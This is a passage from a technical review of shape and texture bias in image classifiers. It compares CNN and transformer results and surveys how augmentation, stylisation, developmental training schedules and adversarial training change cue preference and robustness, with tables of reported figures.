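| Vision transformer | Transformer | 87 | 64% | 92% |
| DeiT | Transformer | 87 | 73% | 93% |
| Swin | Transformer | 88 | 71% | 91% |

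Burgert and colleagues see the similarity between the vision transformer and the ResNet-50 as a challenge to the view that transformers are inherently more shape-oriented. But the similarity doesn't contradict the cue-conflict results, because those measure preference, not reliance.

Architecture may also matter more than this one pair suggests. DeiT and Swin kept more accuracy than any of the CNNs when local shape was removed, but they are about three times as large as the biggest CNN in the study. ConvMixer, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet still depended on local shape, and Burgert and colleagues say limited capacity or inductive bias could be the reason. They acknowledge that nobody has yet systematically separated the effects of architecture and training on these results.

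The hidden layers of recent transformers also encode shape under several kinds of training. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained linear classifiers to separate objects from their background using the activity inside these models. Most of the classifiers still worked when random textures replaced the original ones, whether the transformer had learned from labels, captions or images alone. The experiment doesn't establish that self-attention is necessary for encoding shape.

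### Comparisons with matched training

Hermann and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of self-attention by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with a version in which local self-attention replaces every convolution, training both with the same settings. The attention network had a shape bias of 20.2%, close to the convolutional network's 23.2%. Each attention layer covered only a 7 × 7 neighbourhood, so the result is consistent with Ding and colleagues' view that a layer's spatial reach matters more than whether it uses convolution or attention. It doesn't show what image-wide attention would do under the same training.

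Changing the patch size changes a vision transformer's architecture but keeps its basic operation the same. *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* found that DeiT with 32-pixel patches classified cue-conflict images by shape more often than DeiT with 16-pixel patches, despite lower accuracy on ImageNet. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found the same pattern in other vision transformers and suggests that larger patches may preserve more of an object's shape. With larger patches, a transformer also compares fewer of them, and its input layer compresses each one more, which might discard fine texture.

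Among CNNs, architecture has a modest effect on shape bias. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 with three different objectives, and AlexNet's shape bias was 8 to 16 points higher each time. One possible reason is that AlexNet's final layers receive the position of each feature, while ResNet-50 averages over positions. Among 16 higher-accuracy networks trained with the same settings, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a higher shape bias. Imitating the brain made no consistent difference. Three CORnets, which are CNNs modelled on the primate visual system, had shape biases of 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%, and the one that best matched measurements of brains and behaviour had the middle value.

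Training can change shape bias much more than this. Kim and colleagues' ResNet-50s ranged from 16% to 74%. The highest published scores for transformers, such as 87% for a network with 22 billion weights, come from models that differ from an ordinary CNN in their size and training data as well as their use of attention.

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* compared vision transformers with ConvNeXt, a modern CNN with 7 × 7 kernels. The transformers had a clearly higher shape bias after training on labelled images, but only a marginally higher one after CLIP training on captioned images. Image-wide attention does not ensure that a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts, since two transformers of the same size scored very differently on the anagram test after different training.

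## Data augmentation

Most training recipes randomly alter each photograph every time they use it but keep its label. The alterations determine which cues remain reliable. If an elephant is blue in one copy and speckled in the next, but labelled "elephant" both times, weights that respond to wrinkled grey skin lower the loss less often, so training shifts the network towards whatever still predicts the label. Conversely, an augmentation that hides the outline but leaves the skin visible should push a network towards texture, and random cropping, one of the most common augmentations, has this effect.

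### Repainting ImageNet

For Stylized-ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues repainted each ImageNet image once, drawing the random styles from a collection of 79,434 paintings. Their method, adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), passes the photograph c and the painting s through the early layers f of a trained CNN and rescales the photograph's feature maps:

z = σ(f(s)) · (f(c) − μ(f(c))) / σ(f(c)) + μ(f(s))

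Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature map. The rescaled maps z have the painting's means and standard deviations, but their peaks stay where they were in the photograph's maps. Another network turns z back into an image. A lemur in the photograph keeps its outline and position but takes on the painting's brushstrokes, which are unrelated to its class.

The cue-conflict test images came from a slower, iterative style transfer method, which would have taken far too long for a million images. Using two methods also meant that a network could not do well on the test just by getting used to one algorithm. But both methods rely on the features of a trained CNN, so the training and test images are not fully independent.

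Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet for 60 epochs raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network also reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs without fine-tuning, whereas a network trained on photographs reached only 16.4% on stylised ones. The stylised training started from weights already trained on ImageNet, which makes this asymmetry less striking.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network on both collections together and fine-tuned a copy on ImageNet alone. The table compares all four networks. The shape-bias figures for the last two come from Kim and colleagues.

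| Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 | Object detection | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 22% | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81% | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 37% | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet | 23% | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The detection score measures how well a system built on each network finds and names objects in Pascal VOC photographs. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. The ImageNet-C error is relative to AlexNet, which scores 100, and lower is better.

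The fine-tuned network has the best accuracy and the best detection score, but its shape bias is almost the same as the standard network's. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs makes texture a reliable cue again, so a return to texture would be expected. Some of the effect on shape remains, since Kim and colleagues measured a shape sensitivity of 0.68 for this network and 0.56 for the standard one. The fine-tuned network's gain of 0.6 points on ImageNet may be partly due to extra training. It started from pretrained weights, then trained for 45 epochs on the doubled collection and another 60 on ImageNet, and Geirhos and colleagues report no standard network trained for as long.

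Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shape helps detection because the correct bounding boxes follow the object's outline. However, the network with by far the highest shape bias did not improve at detection. Its weaker performance on ordinary photographs may have cancelled out a benefit from shape, but detection scores do not consistently rise with shape bias.

Training only on stylised images helps a network with some distortions and hurts it with others. In the tests by Geirhos and colleagues, blur was the only distortion that hurt such a network more than the standard one. On the others, which included noise, low contrast and "eidolon" distortions that scramble a picture locally, it often matched people. The same network's results on ImageNet-C were less favourable. Its error was lower than the standard network's on Gaussian noise (71.2 against 79.8) and changed contrast (63.6 against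 71.4), but higher on defocus blur (88.8 against 74.7), JPEG compression (89.3 against 76.8) and changed brightness (79.0 against 56.6). Changing the brightness hardly obscures an object, so much of that last difference probably reflects the network's poor accuracy on photographs in general.

Joint training solved most of the problem with blur. The error on defocus blur fell to 69.6, and the network did better than the standard one on 13 of the 15 corruptions, with slight losses on zoom blur and brightness. Fine-tuning then reversed about three-fifths of the overall gain, so the recipe that gave the best accuracy did not give the best robustness to corruption. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) examines whether stylisation helps because it increases shape bias, by comparing stylised images with other training images.

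### Why cropping favours texture

The standard ImageNet recipe cuts a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each photograph's area and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels. A small crop of an elephant may show little except skin, but it is still labelled "elephant". Across many crops, the skin therefore remains a reliable cue, while the outline is often missing.

Hermann and colleagues tested this explanation by training four CNNs with random crops and again with a crop that always came from the centre.

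| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet top-1, random crops | ImageNet top-1, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Shape bias rose in every network. For ResNet-50, the share of cue-conflict images named by shape rose from 11.7% to 16.3%, and the share named by texture fell from 48.4% to 41.1%, so the rise in shape bias was not due only to a loss of texture recognition. Hermann and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 with the minimum crop size raised in steps from 8% to 64% of the image. As the crops became larger, shape bias rose and accuracy fell.

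The centre-crop version of Inception-ResNet v2 named more shapes at every stage of training, including early on, when memorisation should matter least. Poor training therefore seems unlikely to explain the difference, even though centre-crop networks are less accurate and receive less varied images, which are easier to memorise. The test may also favour these networks, because cue-conflict images show whole objects, as centre crops usually do, and training on centre crops gives a network more practice with complete outlines.

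Cutout and rotation fit the same account. Cutout blanks out a square of the image, and rotation turns it by a multiple of 90 degrees. Both make the outline less reliable but leave most of the texture intact. When Hermann and colleagues added each to centre-crop training, ResNet-50's shape bias fell from 25.2% to 20.3% with cutout and to 19.1% with rotation. (The starting value is lower than the 28.4% in the table because these networks trained without mirror images.) With random crops, neither augmentation noticeably lowered shape bias, perhaps because the crops had already made the outline unreliable.

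### Colour, blur and noise

People see objects in sunlight, in lamplight and at dusk, but most photographs in large collections are well lit. Hermann and colleagues reasoned that training on images with more varied appearance might encourage classifiers to use shape, without repainting the images. They tried colour distortion, which shifts the colours and sometimes removes them; Gaussian blur, which softens the picture; and Gaussian noise, which adds random speckle. They applied each change to a random half of the training images.

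Adding noise had the largest effect of any single change, raising ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7% with random crops and from 25.2% to 42.2% with centre crops. Noise corrupts the fine variations in brightness that distinguish one kind of fur from another, but leaves large outlines visible.

The effects also add up. Each row in the table includes the changes from the rows above it. "Stronger" means each change affects 75% of the images, and "longer" means training for 270 epochs instead of 90.

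| Training | Shape bias | Matches shape | ImageNet top-1 | ImageNet-Sketch top-1 | Stylized-ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 76.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
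| + stronger | 55.2% | 33.3% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| + longer | 62.2% | 38.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

The last network names the shape in more than three times as many cue-conflict images as the first, and it learned to do so from altered photographs rather than paintings. Hermann and colleagues found that, among networks trained with different augmentations, those with more shape bias tended to have lower ImageNet accuracy, roughly the same trade-off as with stylised training.

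However, colour distortion alone accounts for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on ImageNet-Sketch, without lowering accuracy on ImageNet. Over the last three rows, shape bias rises from 36% to 62%, but accuracy on sketches rises by less than a point. Colour distortion turns some training pictures grey, and many sketches have no colour, so its gain may come largely from the model learning not to rely on colour.

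Training settings other than augmentation can also change which cues a classifier uses. In a separate experiment on 16 broad categories, Hermann and colleagues found that higher learning rates, which make larger adjustments to the weights, were associated with higher shape bias. They suggest that larger adjustments make training noisier and so act somewhat like noise added to the images.

### The same pictures with different labels

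Stylisation changes two things together. It makes texture a poor guide to the label, and it adds pictures that look very different from photographs. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, separated these effects. (This is a different group from the one that made LAION-C.) They applied AdaIN to pairs of ImageNet photographs, producing images such as a chimpanzee with the surface of a lemon. One network learned to call this image "chimpanzee" and another to call it "lemon". A third learned a mixed label:

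y = γ · y_shape + (1 − γ) · y_texture

With γ = 0.8, the target is 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. Li and colleagues call this version debiased. They also trained all the networks on the original photographs. The table gives results for ResNet-50. For the last column, Li and colleagues refitted the final layer to classify photographs of materials.

| Label on the mixed pictures | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | Materials |
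|---|---|---|---|
| No mixed pictures | 23.8% | 36.2% | 74.6% |
| Texture | 24.3% | 36.7% | 79.2% |
| Shape | 27.9% | 40.6% | 73.3% |
| Both | 28.4% | 40.8% | 75.8% |

The three networks trained on mixed images all saw the same kind of image, but only those whose labels followed shape improved much on sketches and renditions. The labels therefore had to follow the cue that the new test images preserve, because strange-looking training images alone were not enough. This is some of the clearest evidence for the principle behind augmentation, at least on test sets that favour shape.

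The effect on cue preference was much smaller than with Stylized-ImageNet. Gavrikov and Keuper list a shape bias of 20% for texture labels, 28% for shape labels and 26% for both. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that training still included ordinary photographs. Another is that Li and colleagues used separate versions of batch normalisation, the step that rescales activity inside the network, for photographs and mixed pictures, and used only the photograph version at test time.

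A network that relies on one cue can do badly on classes that need the other. For example, a lemon and an orange are hard to tell apart without texture. In a smaller experiment with 200 classes, the network trained on shape labels did well on obelisks but badly on fur coats. The network trained on texture labels did well on brain coral but badly on trolleybuses, whose surfaces vary with the advertisements on them.

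The mixed label raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 76.9% for ResNet-50 and from 78.6% to 79.8% for ResNet-152. Because the mixed pictures double the amount of training, Li and colleagues also trained standard networks for twice as many epochs. The longer training did not improve ResNet-50 but raised ResNet-152 to 79.1%, leaving 0.7 points of its 1.2-point gain attributable to the mixed pictures and their labels. The exact balance of the label matters little, since any γ from 0.5 to 0.9 beat the standard ResNet-50.

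Averaging the predictions of the shape-labelled and texture-labelled networks gave 77.2% accuracy on ImageNet and an ImageNet-C error of 68.6, compared with 67.5 for the single debiased network and 75.0 for the standard network. Most of the improvement on corrupted images therefore doesn't require a label that combines both cues, although averaging two networks may itself have helped.

### Mixed and composed augmentations

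Several widely used augmentations mix pictures or chain distortions together, usually with no particular cue in mind.

- CutMix divides the label between its two photographs in proportion to the area that each fills.
- AugMix passes a picture through several short chains of simple operations, such as rotation and shifts in tone, and blends the results with the original. It also penalises the network for giving different answers to different versions.
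- DeepAugment sends the picture through an image-to-image network whose weights or activity it has randomly disturbed, which produces smears, odd colours and unusual textures.
- PixMix repeatedly adds or multiplies in pictures with complex structure, such as fractals.

There is little reason to expect CutMix to make a network rely less on texture. The pasted rectangle interrupts the outlines of both objects but leaves their surfaces intact, and the network has to find evidence for two classes in the fragments. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that mixing methods, as a group, did not change shape bias.

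AugMix and DeepAugment distort surfaces much more than outlines and have a larger effect on cue preference. Gavrikov and Keuper list a shape bias of 30% for AugMix, 39% for DeepAugment and 52% for the two together, compared with about 22% for a standard ResNet-50. PixMix reached only 23% after 90 epochs and 26% after 180, although the fractals it mixes into the picture add a lot of fine structure. This small effect could be because PixMix doesn't remove the original texture, which may remain a usable cue.

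Li and colleagues compared several ResNet-50 training recipes on shifted test sets. MoEx, listed with CutMix in the table, replaces the mean and spread of one image's features inside the network with those of another image, and mixes the two images' labels.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.4% | 2.0% | 75.0 | 7.4% |
| CutMix + MoEx | 79.0% | 8.0% | 74.8 | 5.0% |
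| DeepAugment + AugMix | 75.8% | 3.9% | 53.6 | 21.2% |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 60.2% | 2.4% | 77.3 | 56.2% |
| Debiased (mixed label) | 76.9% | 3.5% | 67.5 | 17.4% |

CutMix with MoEx is the best recipe for photographs, including the difficult ones in ImageNet-A, but it doesn't improve accuracy on corrupted images and lowers it on stylised ones. DeepAugment with AugMix shows nearly the opposite pattern. Li and colleagues emphasise that the debiased network improves results in every column, but in each column some other recipe does better.

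The ImageNet-A column calls for some caution because the test set was built from a ResNet-50's errors. Almost any change that makes a ResNet-50 err on different pictures should therefore raise its score a little. The debiased network's gain of 1.5 points amounts to about 110 of the 7,500 photographs.

The shape-texture pictures also help when combined with CutMix, which mixes rectangles from different images. Adding them to CutMix raised the accuracy of ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, from 80.5% to 81.2% and lowered its ImageNet-C error by 5.9.

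### Stylised scenes for segmentation

In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class, such as "road" or "seat belt", to every pixel. Labelling real images this way is slow, so developers often train on computer-generated scenes, which come with exact labels. The surfaces in these scenes look artificial, and a network that relies on their appearance does worse on real images.

Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues (2026), in *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery*, studied this problem for near-infrared cameras in cars. Their pipeline first uses a diffusion model, adapted with a few dozen real infrared images, to redraw each synthetic scene in an infrared style while keeping its edges in place. It then divides the picture into irregular cells, each made up of the pixels nearest to one of a set of scattered points, and uses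 AdaIN to repaint a random selection of cells, each in the style of a different painting. Texture therefore varies within a single road or car seat, while the labels stay the same.

The pipeline reduced the gap between synthetic and real images by up to 63.6% for street scenes and up to 28.4% for car interiors. These figures don't measure stylisation alone, because the first step also makes the training data look somewhat like the real images. Part of the gain may therefore come from the test images being less unfamiliar.

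Heavy stylisation can blur the exact boundaries that segmentation needs. When Li and colleagues used their mixed pictures for segmentation, they reduced the style-transfer strength from 0.5 to 0.2 and gave 95% of the label to shape. Their score rose by 1.1 points to 77.6.

### Training on an infant's view

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, collected measurements of how human sight develops from birth to age 25 and turned them into a training schedule. Each epoch corresponds to some number of months. As the simulated age rises, the images become less blurred, to match the sharpness of human vision at each age, and colour fades in through a weighted average of the grey and full-colour versions of each image.

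The third change concerns contrast. The method splits the picture into its waves and deletes every wave weaker than a threshold:

T = P_max · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the strength of the strongest wave in the picture, t is the simulated age in months, and C is the contrast sensitivity at that age, which runs from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the threshold at birth, and λ controls how quickly it falls. If β is 0.0001, one of the values Lu and colleagues tried, the schedule starts by deleting every wave less than a ten-thousandth as strong as the strongest. By adulthood C is 1 and the threshold is zero, so the schedule deletes nothing.

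Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, which has 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. The standard network had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. A fast schedule, at four months per epoch, increased shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A slower schedule, at two months per epoch, increased shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The slowest schedule produced a shape bias of 90%, which is within the human range. The slower schedule also increased shape bias in eight other architectures, including transformers.

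Contrast mattered more than blur, although earlier work had concentrated on blur. Shape bias was 73% with only the contrast schedule, 41% with only the blur schedule, and 85% with all three changes together. Each figure comes from a single trained network, but the difference between 73% and 41% is large. Lu and colleagues explain that the strong waves in a picture carry the large structures, while weak ones, even at low frequencies, mostly carry texture. Deleting the weak waves therefore removes much of the texture and keeps the sharp, high-contrast edges that blurring would soften.

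Lu and colleagues tested whether the schedule works only because it contains many degraded pictures by running the same degradations in random order. The network trained in the natural order had a clearly higher shape bias from a simulated age of about 20 months onwards, so the order contributes something beyond ordinary augmentation. After stylised training, fine-tuning on normal photographs removed nearly all of the shape preference. The developmental schedule also ends with normal photographs, but the preference survives. The gradual change may help to preserve it, although nobody has compared the two recipes with equal amounts of normal training at the end.

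Results on IllusionBench also suggest that the network learned more than how to choose between cues. The benchmark contains scenes whose elements are arranged into a larger shape, and the network should name the shape instead of the scene. A standard ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of the pictures, one trained on stylised images in 14.3%, and one trained on the slowest schedule in 36.2%. Stylised training also helped very little on the anagram test.

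The network from the slower schedule was about twice as accurate as the standard one on images with severe noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on images with pixelation, compression or similar damage. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports that schedules for colour, sharpness and continuity over time, used individually or together, also made self-supervised networks trained on videos of objects more robust to corruption.

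### Gains on one corruption and losses on another

Before Stylized-ImageNet, researchers had reason to expect augmentation to improve robustness only to the distortions it included. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, had found that networks trained on particular distortions generally did not become robust to others. Geirhos and colleagues refer back to this finding to explain why it matters that their stylised network had never trained on the distortions it handled so well.

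Mintun and colleagues (2021) found that augmentations help most on corruptions that resemble them, which makes some benchmark gains on new distortions harder to interpret. DeepAugment with AugMix has by far the lowest ImageNet-C error in the comparison by Li and colleagues, but it gave no effective robustness on the new photographs of ImageNet-V2. The developmental schedule includes blur, which partly explains its success on blurred images. It also removes weak frequency components, much as JPEG compression does. Its gains on noise and snow are better evidence of generalisation because the schedule contains neither.

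Protection can also trade off across spatial frequencies, as Yin and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. A small experiment by Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, illustrates the problem. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra penalty whenever the first layers responded differently to a picture and to a blurred copy of it:

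loss = classification loss + 0.2 × (mean squared difference between the two responses)

This works much like blur augmentation but acts on the early layers instead of the final output. The table also includes their results for a "push-pull" network, in which a change to the convolutions, modelled on inhibition in the brain, suppresses responses to noise.

| Test images | Standard | Blur penalty | Push-pull |
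|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 84.8% | 84.2% | 82.6% |
| Blur (average) | 70.9% | 72.8% | 70.9% |
| Noise (average) | 51.5% | 49.6% | 65.5% |
| Fog | 70.8% | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Contrast | 53.8% | 52.6% | 49.7% |
| All corruptions | 68.3% | 68.6% | 70.3% |

The blur penalty improved accuracy on blur but reduced it on noise, and the average over all corruptions barely changed. The push-pull network gained 14 points on noise, which is rich in high frequencies, but lost accuracy on fog and contrast, which mainly alter large-scale patterns of light and dark. Its average is the highest of the three only because the gain on noise outweighs the losses elsewhere. Despite their title, Ranabhat and colleagues did not measure shape bias, so their results don't establish whether blur training made the network use shape more.

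## Adversarial training

Adversarial training alters each photograph in whatever way most increases the network's current error, rather than at random as data augmentation does, and trains the network to label the altered photograph correctly. Researchers developed it as a defence against adversarial attacks. People can barely see the alterations, but training on them can more than triple the shape bias of a ResNet-50.

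### The objective

Ordinary training searches for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over photographs x and their labels y. Adversarial training puts a second search inside the first. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, write it as follows, with E for the average over the training set:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

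Here f is the network, ℓ is the loss and δ is the perturbation, a list of changes to the pixel values. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation within this budget can cause, and the outer minimisation finds weights that keep this loss low.

Researchers usually measure that size in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 4/255 allows every red, green and blue value to move by up to 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. If each value ranges from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 3 allows all of them to change by about 2/255, or nine of them to change from 0 to 1.

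Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with PGD, the usual method of attack. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, used an ℓ2 budget of 3. One of their training steps works like this:

1. Run a batch of photographs through the network and calculate how a small change to each pixel value would affect the loss.
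2. Move each photograph a distance of 0.5 in the direction that raises its loss fastest.
3. If the total change to a photograph now exceeds 3, scale it back to 3.
4. Repeat until each photograph has moved seven times.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs, using the original labels.

Each training step therefore takes about eight forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. The weights have changed by the time the same photograph comes up again, so the search produces a different perturbation.

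### Why faint detail becomes unreliable

An attack that can change each pixel value by up to 4/255 can erase fine lines in an elephant's skin that differ from their surroundings by 3/255, or replace them with the opposite pattern. Weights that respond to these lines therefore no longer reliably lower the loss. If the elephant is 100/255 darker than the sky behind it, the same attack can only reduce the difference to 92/255, so the outline remains a useful cue.

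Most of a photograph's signal strength is in its low frequencies, so fine detail is often faint enough for an attack to overwrite. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) offers this as a possible explanation for the rise in shape bias. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to high frequencies, so it relies more on the low frequencies that carry an object's overall layout. However, attacks within the perturbation budget make any faint pattern unreliable, including a faint contour, and leave bold textures such as a zebra's stripes intact.

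Tests with filtered images support the claim that adversarially trained networks rely less on high frequencies than standard ones do. Zhang and Zhu removed the high frequencies from photographs in Caltech-256, a dataset of 257 object categories. A standard ResNet-18 recognised 15.8% of the images it had classified correctly before filtering, and an adversarially trained one recognised 71.1%. When only the high frequencies remained, the standard network recognised 16.5% and the adversarially trained one 3.6%.

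The effect is weaker on ImageNet. Gavrikov and Keuper divided each ResNet-50's accuracy on low-pass images by its accuracy on ordinary ones. The ratio rose from 0.62 for the network trained without perturbations to 0.78 for the one trained at the largest ℓ∞ budget, 8/255. But ordinary accuracy fell so far at 8/255 that the network recognised only about 43% of the low-pass images, compared with 47% for the network trained without perturbations. The network trained at 1/255 recognised more than either, about 53%. Training can also increase shape bias without increasing the use of low frequencies, since the ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet has a ratio of only 0.56.

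Chen and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the filters. Adversarial training made AlexNet's first-layer filters visibly smoother, and adding noise to a photograph then hardly changed the smoothness of that layer's output. A measure of roughness, averaged over all convolutional layers, fell by about 40% in AlexNet and GoogLeNet. But it rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0, even though that network's shape bias increased the most, so smoother filters can't be the whole explanation.

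Zhang and Zhu suggest that the effects of adversarial training may depend heavily on the type of attack. They examined a network trained against attacks that warp the image instead of changing its pixel values within a budget. Its resistance to PGD attacks was similar to that of a standard network.

### Evidence for greater use of shape

Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training raised shape bias on cue-conflict images from 26% to 65% in AlexNet, from 25% to 66% in GoogLeNet and from 22% to 70% in ResNet-50. They also altered ordinary ImageNet photographs to remove mainly shape or mainly texture. For each architecture, they used only photographs that the standard and adversarially trained versions both classified correctly, so both had 100% accuracy before the alterations. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

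| Altered photographs | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Cut into squares and shuffled | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| Stylised | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| Reduced to pure black and white | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| Silhouettes | 4.0% | 22.3% |
| ImageNet-C corruptions | 56.9% | 48.8% |

Adversarial training makes the network lose more accuracy when an image's layout is disrupted and less when its texture is removed. The pattern is weaker in the other architectures. After adversarial training, AlexNet gained less than two points on silhouettes, and GoogLeNet did slightly worse on stylised images (12.5% against 13.7%).

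Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, and a poorly trained network might use different cues for that reason alone. Zhang and Zhu ruled this out by testing an underfitted network, which was trained on unaltered photographs but was about as accurate as some of the adversarially trained ones. They used stylised versions of images that each network had originally classified correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the standard network still classified 7.3% of these correctly and the underfitted one 7.2%, compared with 15% to 21% for the nine adversarially trained networks. On stylised Caltech-256 images, the adversarially trained networks beat the standard one by only three to six points, but the underfitted network did worse than all of them.

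Gavrikov and colleagues extended the comparison to more architectures and to both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3 raised the share of cue-conflict images that a ResNet-50 named by shape from 17% to 44%. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which lowers ordinary accuracy by about as much, raised it to 43%. The share also rose in XCiT-S12, a small transformer, from 26% to 47%. People named 78% of the images by shape. On stylised photographs, adversarial training raised the CNNs' accuracy but lowered the transformer's from 58% to 49%.

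The ResNet-50's errors also became more like people's. Error consistency, which measures how much the network and people agree on which images they get right and wrong beyond what accuracy alone would produce, rose from 17.9% to 23.9% with the ℓ2 budget of 3. This average includes the cue-conflict images, on which a network that classifies by shape more often will agree more with people.

### The cost of a larger budget

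Gavrikov and Keuper tested ResNet-50s whose training settings differed only in the norm and the budget. The table shows some of these models. The attack in the last column has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255.

| Training budget | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 75.8% | 40.9% | 35.8% | 18.9% |
| ℓ2, 0.25 | 34% | 74.1% | 42.0% | 38.2% | 61.2% |
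| ℓ2, 1 | 48% | 70.4% | 38.8% | 39.0% | 64.4% |
| ℓ2, 3 | 65% | 62.8% | 34.6% | 37.0% | 59.5% |
| ℓ2, 5 | 69% | 56.1% | 30.7% | 33.1% | 53.6% |
| ℓ∞, 0.5/255 | 37% | 73.7% | 40.1% | 39.4% | 65.1% |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 45% | 72.0% | 38.8% | 41.0% | 66.4% |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 54% | 69.1% | 37.5% | 39.3% | 65.3% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62% | 63.9% | 33.7% | 38.9% | 61.2% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% | 34.8% | 52.6% |

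Shape bias rises steadily with the budget, while accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by as much as 21 points. Accuracy on corrupted images hardly changes at small budgets but falls at larger ones.

Adversarially trained networks can be particularly weak on low-contrast images. In tests by Gavrikov and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 84% of these images, people 66%, and a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 only 32%. They suggest that because adversarial examples have nearly the same mix of frequencies as ordinary photographs, training on them may hurt accuracy on images with a different mix. The drop may also have a simpler cause, since lowering the contrast makes the whole object faint and adversarial training teaches a network to disregard faint differences. However, when Zhang and Zhu lowered contrast by pushing all pixel values towards mid-grey,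 standard and adversarially trained networks lost accuracy to a similar degree.

Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy on renditions and on attacked photographs rises with shape bias, peaks when shape bias is near 50%, and then falls. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that a balance of shape and texture works best for both kinds of image in this group. They caution that these networks are very similar to one another and that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

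The table suggests that the peak occurs only because the test attack is weak. Dividing accuracy under attack by ordinary accuracy gives 25% for the network trained without perturbations, 92% for the one trained at 1/255 and 96% for the one trained at 8/255. Beyond 1/255, larger budgets raise this ratio only slightly, and the loss of ordinary accuracy soon outweighs the gain. A stronger test attack would probably move the peak towards larger budgets and higher shape bias.

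The same division for ImageNet-R gives 47%, 57% and 64%, so the decline on renditions also reflects a general loss of accuracy. A network that relies about equally on shape and texture can exceed 41%. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has a shape bias of 52% and reaches 46.8% on ImageNet-R, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### Gained shape or lost texture

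Kim and colleagues compared twelve of these adversarially trained ResNet-50s with a standard one. On cue-conflict images, the adversarially trained networks shifted significantly towards shape (p = 5.2 × 10⁻⁵). On the REFINED-BIAS images, which show one cue at a time, the balance between shape and texture did not change significantly (p = 0.49). All twelve networks were slightly less sensitive to texture than the standard one. Only two, both trained with very small budgets, were clearly more sensitive to shape. Shape sensitivity was lowest at the largest ℓ2 budget.

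The rise in shape answers from 17% to 44% on cue-conflict images could mean that the networks learned to use shape, or only that they became less sensitive to texture. A standard ResNet-50 already encodes much of an object's shape, so weakening the texture evidence could lead it to classify more of these images by shape without any new ability.

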